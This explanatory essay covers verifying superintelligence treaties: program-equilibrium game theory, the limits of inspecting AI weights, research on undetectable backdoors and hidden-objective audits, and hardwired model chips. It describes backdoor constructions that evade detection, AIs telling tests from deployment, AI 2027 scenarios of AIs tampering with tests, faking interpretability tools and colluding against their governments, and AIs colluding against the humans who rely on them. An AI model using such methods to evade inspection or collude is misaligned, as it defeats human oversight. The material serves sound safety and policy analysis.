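The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Critch and colleagues outline why it holds. Their outline uses the sentence Ψ: "If the axioms prove this sentence, both programs cooperate." Logicians can construct such a sentence much as programmers write a program containing its own text.

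Ψ is the statement "if the axioms prove Ψ, both programs cooperate." Suppose the axioms prove Ψ. Checking a proof is a computation, so the axioms also prove that they prove Ψ. From these two facts they prove that both programs cooperate, and the programs do cooperate when such a proof exists. So if the axioms prove Ψ, both programs cooperate. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

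The argument can't be reversed to show that two FairBots defect. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise, so its defection doesn't depend on finding a proof of defection.

Unlike the identity program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. The two versions can use somewhat different axioms, as long as they share enough to carry out the derivation.

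### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it searches forever when no proof exists. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate.

Programs can cooperate despite this limit. If each program had to retrace the other's search, which includes a search by the first program, and so on, no proof of k characters would be long enough. Critch avoids this regress by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with the limit k, such as "both programs cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the axioms prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

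In the later paper by Critch and colleagues, "fast enough" means faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because the proof only has to contain the limit, not repeat the steps of the search. A limit of a billion characters takes ten digits to write, so a proof that refers to it can be far shorter than a billion characters.

Two FairBots with high enough limits therefore cooperate, even if their limits differ. Critch extends this to any two programs he calls "fair". Roughly, a fair program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, where the limit on the proof's length rises with the length of the opponent's code.

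The search could still take far too long, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search in any order. If both tried the known proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. This works for programs whose authors expected them to meet. It helps less against a large neural network, because proving anything about such a system's output may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper and colleagues note. FairBot defects against a program it can't analyze, even if that program would cooperate.

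### Two variations on FairBot

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it would get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail the second test, so PrudentBot exploits them. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that a defector cooperates. The Peano axioms alone can't prove this, because if they were inconsistent they would prove everything, including that a defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore assumes they are consistent when it tries to prove how the opponent treats defectors. With no limit on proof length, it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. *Formalization,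 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) constructs a version with a limit, but whether that version still cooperates with either depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof of consistency has to be.

Critch and colleagues studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. It looks more cooperative than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other when their proof-search limits are high enough, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate. A proof that both copies of the first program will defect would cause both to defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both copies find it.

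Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when FairBot, the suspicious program, meets the trusting one, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into the trusting program. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, the swap also turns every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length. So if both programs have the same limit on proof length, they must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and gets 3, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

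Critch and colleagues think the result could apply to human institutions. Two organizations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, and becoming transparent might then cause both to defect. They suggest that institutions should adopt FairBot's rule before becoming transparent. A treaty that each party keeps until it has evidence of a violation somewhat resembles the trusting program. But arms inspectors usually look for violations that have already happened, while these programs act on predictions, so the warning applies only to parties that can predict each other in detail, as two superintelligences might.

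Even specialists can misjudge how programs will behave in these games. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. An exercise they marked as easy states that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone once the limit on its proof search is high enough. If the program finds the proof, it defects, so the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true simply because the program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whatever the opponent does. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check their proofs to avoid such errors.

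### Running the other program

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. The obvious approach is to copy whatever the simulated opponent does, but two programs that both do this never finish, because each simulation starts another.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a small change, which Oesterheld (2022) restates in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as input, and copies the result.

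When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a small chance ε of cooperating without simulating the other program, so the chain is certain to end. The last run cooperates, the run that simulated it copies this, and each earlier run does the same, so both copies always cooperate.

To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent defects with probability d. Oesterheld's program copies it unless it cooperates without looking, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d. In the treaty game, a player gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 if the other side defects. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

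2 + d − 2(1 − ε)d = 2 − (1 − 2ε)d.

If ε is at most 1/2, the last term is never negative, and the opponent can't do better than the 2 points it gets by cooperating. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does best by always defecting. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3.

A smaller ε deters defection more strongly but makes the chain longer. A chain averages 1/ε runs, including the one that makes the real decision. At ε = 0.1, that is ten runs, and a program that always defects averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points. At ε = 0.01, it averages only 1.02 points, but the chain averages 100 runs. Even ten runs of a superintelligence that fills several datacenters could require a lot of computation.

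Unlike proof, simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret, but it has two weaknesses. With probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates with a program that always defects, and then gets nothing. More seriously, the simulated opponent must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. In the theory it can't, because it receives the same kind of input either way. A real AI might notice the difference, cooperate in the simulation and defect outside it, much as DeepCent-2 could have tampered with the tests in its own datacenters.

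### Whether different designs cooperate

Two rivals that write their programs separately may choose different designs. The table shows how each program treats three kinds of opponents, assuming the proof-based programs can search far enough.

| Program | A reworded copy of itself | A program that always cooperates | A program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity program** | Defects | Defects | Defects |
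| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Cooperate unless there is proof of defection** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Oesterheld's simulation program** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

Oesterheld showed that FairBot, PrudentBot and his own program all cooperate with one another, after one adjustment to PrudentBot. They also cooperate with a variant of FairBot that only needs to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. The identity program does not cooperate with any of them.

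FairBot and the simulation program cooperate with each other even though their methods are so different. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulation program will cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, the simulation program does too, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates without checking what FairBot does. A proof that the simulation program cooperates would therefore lead the simulation program to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

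PrudentBot needs the adjustment because it rejects any opponent that cooperates with a program that always defects, and the simulation program sometimes does. Oesterheld's version accepts an opponent that defects against such programs with probability at least θ. It and the simulation program cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.1 PrudentBot can require a defection probability as high as 90%. Oesterheld's results mostly ignore limits on proof length. With a limit, PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot again depends on the unsolved problem about consistency proofs.

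Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues simulated which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They took eight programs, including FairBot, the trusting program and one that always defects, and let each become more common when it earned more than average. Every population started as a random mixture and ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This suggests that cooperation has some natural advantage when programs can read each other fully. But two superintelligences negotiating a treaty meet only once and have no population of earlier treaties to learn from.

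### More than two players

The later scenario from the AI Futures Project has three AIs making a deal, and simulation becomes harder with three. Suppose each of Oesterheld's programs has a 0.1 probability of cooperating without simulating anyone, and otherwise simulates both opponents. Each run then starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow at every level. A formula that Cooper and colleagues derive implies that the process has at most a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

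They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, giving them the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs therefore get lower counts, so every chain of simulations ends. A program's count doesn't show whether it is making the real decision or being simulated. The number of simulations can still grow very quickly, but many are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

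If these programs share random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. This is almost the full folk theorem, and it doesn't require the programs to have identical texts.

Programs that rely on simulation can't achieve this without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show why with a game in which three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. The threat of lawyers could keep everyone cooperating, but only if two pirates carry it out together.

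Suppose one pirate defects three quarters of the time. The other two detect this through separate simulations with separate random numbers, so often only one of them hires a lawyer and the punishment fails. The defector averages 10.75 pieces if the others respond by hiring lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by running off themselves, both more than it would get by cooperating. More elaborate simulation programs can sustain some deals that these can't, but Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this type cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates.

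### What the theory assumes

The program game builds three conditions into its rules:

1. The code that each side shows is the code that runs.
2. Nobody can change the code after the other side has read it.
3. The code controls the actions that matter.

Critch and colleagues assume that each agent comes with a valid copy of its source code. This is harmless in mathematics, but most of the problem for two hostile superintelligences is establishing that the copy is valid.

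If a government can run different code from the code it shows, it could show its rival FairBot and secretly run a program that always defects. The rival's program would find a proof that FairBot cooperates, cooperate in return and get 0, while the cheater would get 3. Knowing this, the rival should ignore any code it receives.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general form of this point, in a version of the theory where programs may have only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always get any action it likes by swapping its program for one that the opponent can't tell apart from the original. Then equilibria with definite programs can produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the treaty game, this leaves only mutual defection. This is because the opponent's response can depend only on what it observes, so a player that changes its action without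 changing what the opponent observes will get the same response as before, and may as well defect.

A side that shows its real code could still replace it a minute later. The program game avoids this because each player submits a program only once, and the game ends as soon as the programs have acted. A treaty has to hold for years, during which each government could retrain its AI or load another. An AI that can modify itself could also change its code after inspection without its owner's help.

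In the program game, the program's output is the player's action, so nobody can overrule it. In a real treaty, even unchangeable code is useless if it doesn't control the weapons. A government might run FairBot in an open datacenter and leave its missiles under the command of officers who don't know about it. The AI might also keep a hidden copy elsewhere that acts on different instructions.

Critch and colleagues describe an agreement between two institutions that has the same limit. Each institution inspects the other, and both sign a document concluding that they will cooperate. They stress that the document only triggers a commitment each institution has already built into its rules, culture and staff, and adds no means of enforcement. The document therefore has no effect if those commitments aren't real.

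Program equilibrium therefore depends on a device like the locked chips of *AI 2027* and can't replace them. To meet the first condition, the chip has to give reliable evidence of which program it is running. To meet the second, it has to run only programs that the treaty allows. To meet the third, such chips have to run enough of each country's military and industry that no government could act effectively without them, which is the purpose of the supermajority in the slowdown ending.

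If the two countries had such chips, the theory would offer them an alternative to Consensus-1. Each side could keep its own AI, as long as that AI followed a rule like FairBot's and the other side could verify this. The two AIs wouldn't have to be identical or share any goals. But each government would have to let its enemy study the AI its security depended on, which the Chinese leaders refused to do with DeepCent-2.

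## How much of an AI's design can be inspected

In a program game, each player receives a true copy of the other's code. The equivalent for Safer-4 would be a copy of DeepCent-2's weights that both sides knew to be genuine. Safer-4 could run the copy on any input, but it still wouldn't know what DeepCent-2 was trying to achieve or how it would behave in a situation nobody had tested.

Having an AI's weights, understanding them and proving something about its behavior are different things, though talk of one AI "reading" another often blurs them. The weights are a long list of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can compute the network's output for a given input. Understanding them means knowing which parts of the network do what, well enough to predict its behavior in new cases. A proof covers every possible input, including those no tester thought of. A treaty needs something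 close to a proof, because a single untested input could trigger an attack.

### Why a copy is not enough

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property. The theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

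No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever order an attack. If someone had a perfect checker for this, they could take any harmless program P and write a new program that runs P silently and orders an attack once P stops. The new program would order an attack if and only if P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

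A treaty can partly avoid this problem, because the parties don't need a checker that works on every program. They can accept only programs that have a simple enough form or come with a proof, and refuse the rest, much as FairBot defects against a program it can't analyze. And if a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length, an inspector could in principle check it by trying every input. But there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 100, so the inspector needs a test that finds bad behavior without trying them all. For some networks, cryptographers have strong evidence that no such test exists.

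### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any customer how to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds that it works well.

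The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. The dishonest one produces a classifier and a key, and anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a classifier noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

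One method of planting a backdoor works on any model. The trainer adds a component that changes the output when it finds a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. But this guarantee holds only against testers who can query the model without seeing inside it. An inspector with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

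The second construction withstands inspection even if the inspector has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, but it covers only two kinds of simple network. One uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other has a single hidden layer. Training in both begins by filling a layer with random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data, follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with those numbers, so that they contain a secret pattern but look random to any efficient test.

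These guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. For the first kind of network, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems too. For the second kind, the problem is finding a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has planted in a random graph. Most cryptographers expect both kinds of problem to stay hard, but nobody has proved it.

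The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues are narrower than their conclusion that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For an inspector who holds the weights, the theorems cover only two shallow designs, not the deep networks behind language models. They also concern a single wrong classification, whereas a backdoor that broke a treaty would have to trigger a long series of actions.

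Their attack also fails if the trainer doesn't control the random numbers. They suggest that the client could supply the numbers, or that several parties could generate them together, which keeps them random as long as one party is honest. This is a reason to build an AI jointly rather than inspect it afterward. America and China could produce the random numbers for Consensus-1 together and check that the training used them. It is too late to do this for an AI that one side has already trained alone. Even in joint training, proving that every step was done correctly takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof helps less if one side chose the training method.

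### What later work has settled

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* left open whether deep networks could hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to a class of deep networks and to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size a scrambled version came from. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that this technique is far from practical and that the scheme requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits. Parties to a treaty could ban such circuits.

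Bogdanov and colleagues offer a more natural construction for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image. The dishonest trainer again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated, which gives the trainer a secret vector z. Adding z to any input produces a clearly different input that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find any pair of inputs that the network confuses nearly as badly without knowing z.

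This backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even a test with unlimited computing power can hardly tell the two kinds of network apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the best possible test has an advantage of √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000-fold compression, that is about 1%.

The difference matters if the inspector is a superintelligence. If it found a fast way to solve lattice problems, it could break the 2022 construction that depends on them. It still couldn't tell whether someone had planted a statistically undetectable backdoor, because honest networks of this type also contain such confusable pairs. But it could find the pairs itself and learn how the network can be misled, so the trainer would lose the advantage.

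Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the lattice-based version of the 2022 result. Someone without the key can produce stronger misleading inputs than the key allows, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) establishes a more general limit by treating backdoor defense as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker's backdoor must work for a trigger chosen at random. If computing power is unlimited, defense is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defense is easier than learning for some classes of functions, but impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation. General-purpose programs are surely rich enough, so an inspector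 has reason to insist on a restricted design.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (the result wraps around at n) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the defender picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so at most about 45% of attempts go wrong, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the program is never given that pair to add directly.

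The method works because addition has a structure that lets one question stand in for many others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows of a similar structure in the problem of what a superintelligence should do to uphold a treaty.

### What auditors have found in real models

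An attacker can also plant a backdoor by adding bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't produce a trigger that is easy for the attacker to install but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct. This is because, if training on a certain number of labeled examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes it too.

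Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to output a fixed hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success rose together. When it depended on a key that was cryptographically hard to recover, both stayed at chance, because the model couldn't learn the trigger either.

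The proof doesn't apply to a trainer who sets weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the constructions described above. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that having the weights doesn't by itself provide representative ones. Investigators can collect some examples after an ordinary cyberattack, but a government that planned to use its trigger only once, on the day it broke the treaty, would give inspectors none beforehand.

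Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even by exploiting their flaws. They gave it invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it not to admit its objective. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

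Access evidently mattered, but with four teams and one model, the exercise can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. The difference matters for a treaty because the successful teams could search the documents from which the model had learned its objective, and a rival would hand over such documents only if it had nothing to hide or had edited them first.

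*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behavior using different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model in varied ways, although tools that examine the network's internals sometimes helped. Behaviors were harder to find in models trained more thoroughly not to confess them.

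In both studies, the people who hid the behavior wanted the research to succeed, and they used ordinary training methods. The results are therefore encouraging for a developer checking whether its own model has accidentally picked up a bad goal. But an adversary who expects inspection can obtain the same tools, run them on its own model and keep changing the model until they detect nothing. The studies measure how well auditors do before an adversary has adapted to them.

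*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes one inspection that works and one that fails. In the slowdown ending, investigators isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. This works because OpenBrain owns the system and has its earlier versions. A rival inspecting only the final weights would have no earlier copies to compare. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. A government that used its adversary's inspection software would face the same risk.

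Duclaux and colleagues use program games to describe another limit of testing behavior alone. An observer who sees only how a program acts on test inputs won't notice if its owner changes its behavior on every other input. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real situation. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can distinguish them because its tests are systematically shorter and simpler than its daily work.

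### If the design were readable code

Agent-5 differs from today's networks in that much of it is readable code. To build it, Agent-4 first studies tiny networks until it can explain them and extracts the algorithms they have learned. It then uses the techniques that scale on larger networks and finally on itself. Humans at OpenBrain can read all of the code but can't understand it. Another superintelligence might understand it, which would let two AIs inspect designs that no human could.

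Readable code would help an inspector because an unexplained constant stands out in a program. An inspector would have little basis for objecting to a block of a few billion unexplained weights, since every neural network has them. Cryptographers take the constants in their designs from public sources, such as the digits of pi, so that nobody can suspect them of choosing the constants for a secret purpose. Two superintelligences could similarly require every number in the design to have a stated reason or come from a joint random draw. This would block the known attacks that depend on tampering with random numbers.

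Readable code also makes it more realistic to prove things about a program. Over about two months, Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of about 159,000 lines of formal proofs about programs that read each other's code. They didn't have to trust the agents, because a small, separate program checks every step. A weaker AI might check a stronger one's proofs in a similar way. But the programs in these proofs are only a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between them and language models.

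The same understanding helps the builder, because an AI that knows how its own design works can put a hidden condition exactly where it wants instead of hoping that training will produce one. In *AI 2027*, for example, the government runs copies of Agent-5 on isolated machines to handle classified material, and the copies contain subtle backdoors that let them pass useful secrets to the rest of the collective. Code can also be obfuscated, and the limit that Christiano and colleagues found applies to code as much as to networks. An inspector who is ten times smarter can read more code, but it can't efficiently undo a good obfuscation if the cryptographic assumptions are true.

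Who decides the form of the design probably determines which side gains more. If one party presents a finished AI and the other has to find what is wrong with it, the builder has the advantage, because it needs only one hiding place while the inspector has to examine everything. If the inspector can reject any part whose purpose it can't verify, the builder has to explain the design, and obfuscated code fails automatically. Joint construction allows such a rule in principle, although the earlier problem of the weaker party remains, since a party that understands less of the design will have to reject more of it. Inspection of an existing rival mostly doesn't allow it. Beijing could make DeepCent-2 readable on request only by replacing it with a new system, which would mean the parties were building a successor rather than inspecting an existing AI.

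### What partial knowledge is worth

Two rivals are unlikely to understand each other completely, so Duclaux and colleagues studied whether rivals can cooperate with only partial understanding. They changed the program game so that each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each.

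This version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of all the possible opponent programs that it can prove would cooperate with it if they knew what it was. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which measures its caution. With α = 0.8, it cooperates if it assigns 85% probability to the opponent being FairBot and 15% to it being a program that always defects. Unlike the original FairBot, it can then be exploited, because the opponent may be the defector.

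How likely a rival's compliance must be before a side should join a treaty depends on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with having no treaty, a side that complies gains G if its rival also complies and loses L if its rival cheats. Complying is better than staying out if the chance that the rival complies is above L/(L + G). In the treaty game described earlier, G and L are both 1, so the chance must be above 50%. If L were 99 times G, it would have to be above 99%.

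Duclaux and colleagues reused the eight programs from their earlier population simulations. They varied how much a program learned about its opponent, using two kinds of signal. One reflected how differently two programs behave, and the other how much their source code differs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also tried nine levels of caution. At each setting, they calculated the equilibria and reran the simulations.

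Full cooperation appeared abruptly. With α = 0.8 and behavioral signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The threshold rose with caution:

| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, behavioral signal | Transparency needed, source-code signal |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
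| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. These results assume one answer to the unsolved problem about consistency proofs. If the other answer is correct, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

When the stakes are low, a little knowledge of the other side can be enough, but a treaty on which a country's survival depends calls for α close to 1, where the programs needed almost complete transparency. The figures may also be too optimistic about adversaries, because the opponent is always one of eight known programs, and none of them is a defector designed to look like FairBot. If both players could change their programs undetectably, for example by adding a backdoor that let them take over their AI's decisions, the result of Duclaux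 and colleagues described earlier would apply, and only the equilibria of the original game would remain.

Duclaux and colleagues were studying AIs that are supposed to monitor or criticize one another, not trying to help AIs make treaties. When such AIs cooperate, they are colluding against the humans who rely on them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the more Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 can learn about each other, the more easily they can strike a deal that both governments would reject.

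### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents can sometimes use a single number instead of reading each other's code. In the game studied in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent learns only how different its policy is from the other's. The paper argues that this is more realistic than full transparency, which is rare in practice and awkward for neural networks, because at least one network would have to take as input another at least as large as itself.

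In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than their own threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1. Player 1 cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. Player 2 cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time. In the treaty game, defecting gives the defector 1 point and takes 2 points from the other player. Player 1 therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.2 from player 2's, ending up with the same 2 points as before. If defecting took 3 points from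 the other player instead, player 1 would lose 0.1 overall. Neither player can gain by being slightly less cooperative than the other, because the other player detects the difference and defects more often in response.

With the right measure of difference, this method can support any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to by punishing it, as full transparency can. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that it can reduce the bargaining problem. For a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, and for measures that satisfy some natural conditions, only one equilibrium is Pareto-optimal (neither player can gain without the other losing), and it gives both players the same payoff. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and in their experiments, two randomly initialized policies that took turns adapting to each other usually ended up there. Policies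 that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents found partly cooperative equilibria.

Two AIs from rival countries would need someone to measure how different they are, and both would have to trust the result. They would also have to be similar in how they make the decision at hand, which is the similarity the theory is about. Two networks could share almost all their weights and still differ in the one circuit that decides whether to break the treaty. If an American AI discovered that a Chinese one came from the same code base, it would have some reason to expect similar behavior, but the Chinese government could have added a backdoor to its copy.

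### Language models that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play these games by submitting programs instead of moves. The models saw their opponents' code and could revise their own over repeated rounds. Some wrote cooperative programs, some wrote programs that maximized their own payoffs, and others wrote deceptive programs, which had to mislead opponents who could read all of the code.

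These models read and wrote short programs, not each other's weights. A language model can submit a transparent program to play a game on its behalf while its reasons for choosing that program stay hidden in the network. This is useful if the program alone controls what happens next. A government could in principle put its weapons under the control of a small, readable program without exposing its AI. But the program would have to determine whether a strange event was an accident or an attack, and to do that well it would probably have to rely on the AI, which nobody can read.

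## Chips that run only one AI

Understanding a rival's AI is useful only while the rival's computers keep running it. Ordinary AI chips can't ensure that they do. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training and running large models, will multiply whatever numbers its owner loads onto it. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore give Consensus-1 hardware that can run nothing else, but they don't say how it would work.

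Engineers could build such hardware in two ways. A hardwired chip has the AI's weights built into its circuits, so it can't run any other AI. A signature-checking chip could run many AIs, but it starts only those with an approved digital signature. Both would build on existing technology, but companies developed that technology to save electricity or protect customers' data, not to restrain a hostile government.

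### Wiring a model into the silicon

A normal AI chip keeps a model's weights in fast memory beside the processor and fetches them repeatedly as it produces text. Taalas, a Canadian startup founded in 2023, avoids this by building the weights into the chip that does the arithmetic. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip has about 53 billion transistors, or between six and seven per weight.

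Taalas measured its HC1 producing about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for one user. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), the HC1 is ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, another maker of fast AI hardware, and uses a tenth of the power. A country that switched to hardwired chips might therefore gain computing power, as long as it only wanted to run the AI built into them.

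The leading models are much larger than this. kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which many such chips together run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens per second per user. At the HC1's density, that model would fill 84 chips. Nobody knows how many weights a superintelligence would need, but size alone doesn't seem to rule out wiring one into chips.

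To change the model, Taalas has to make new chips. A chip has a layer of transistors under many layers of metal wiring, and Taalas changes only two of the metal layers for each model. It says that, working with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, it can go from a model it has never seen to working cards in about two months. The only available cost figure is Taalas's claim, reported in Intelligibberish's blog post *Taalas HC1* (2026), that customizing the chips costs a hundredth as much as training the model.

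The HC1 would still fail as a treaty chip because Taalas lets customers adjust the model. The chip accepts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that modify the wired weights. A typical weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Together, those two matrices have only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many, but they can still noticeably change how the model behaves. A rank-4,096 adapter could replace the matrix with any other. A treaty version of the chip would have to leave adapters out or wire them in as well.

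Large companies are taking the idea seriously for commercial reasons. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. AMD completed the purchase in November for up to $2.9 billion, according to the Russian-language report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). It plans to use the technology alongside its general-purpose chips, but hasn't said in which products or when.

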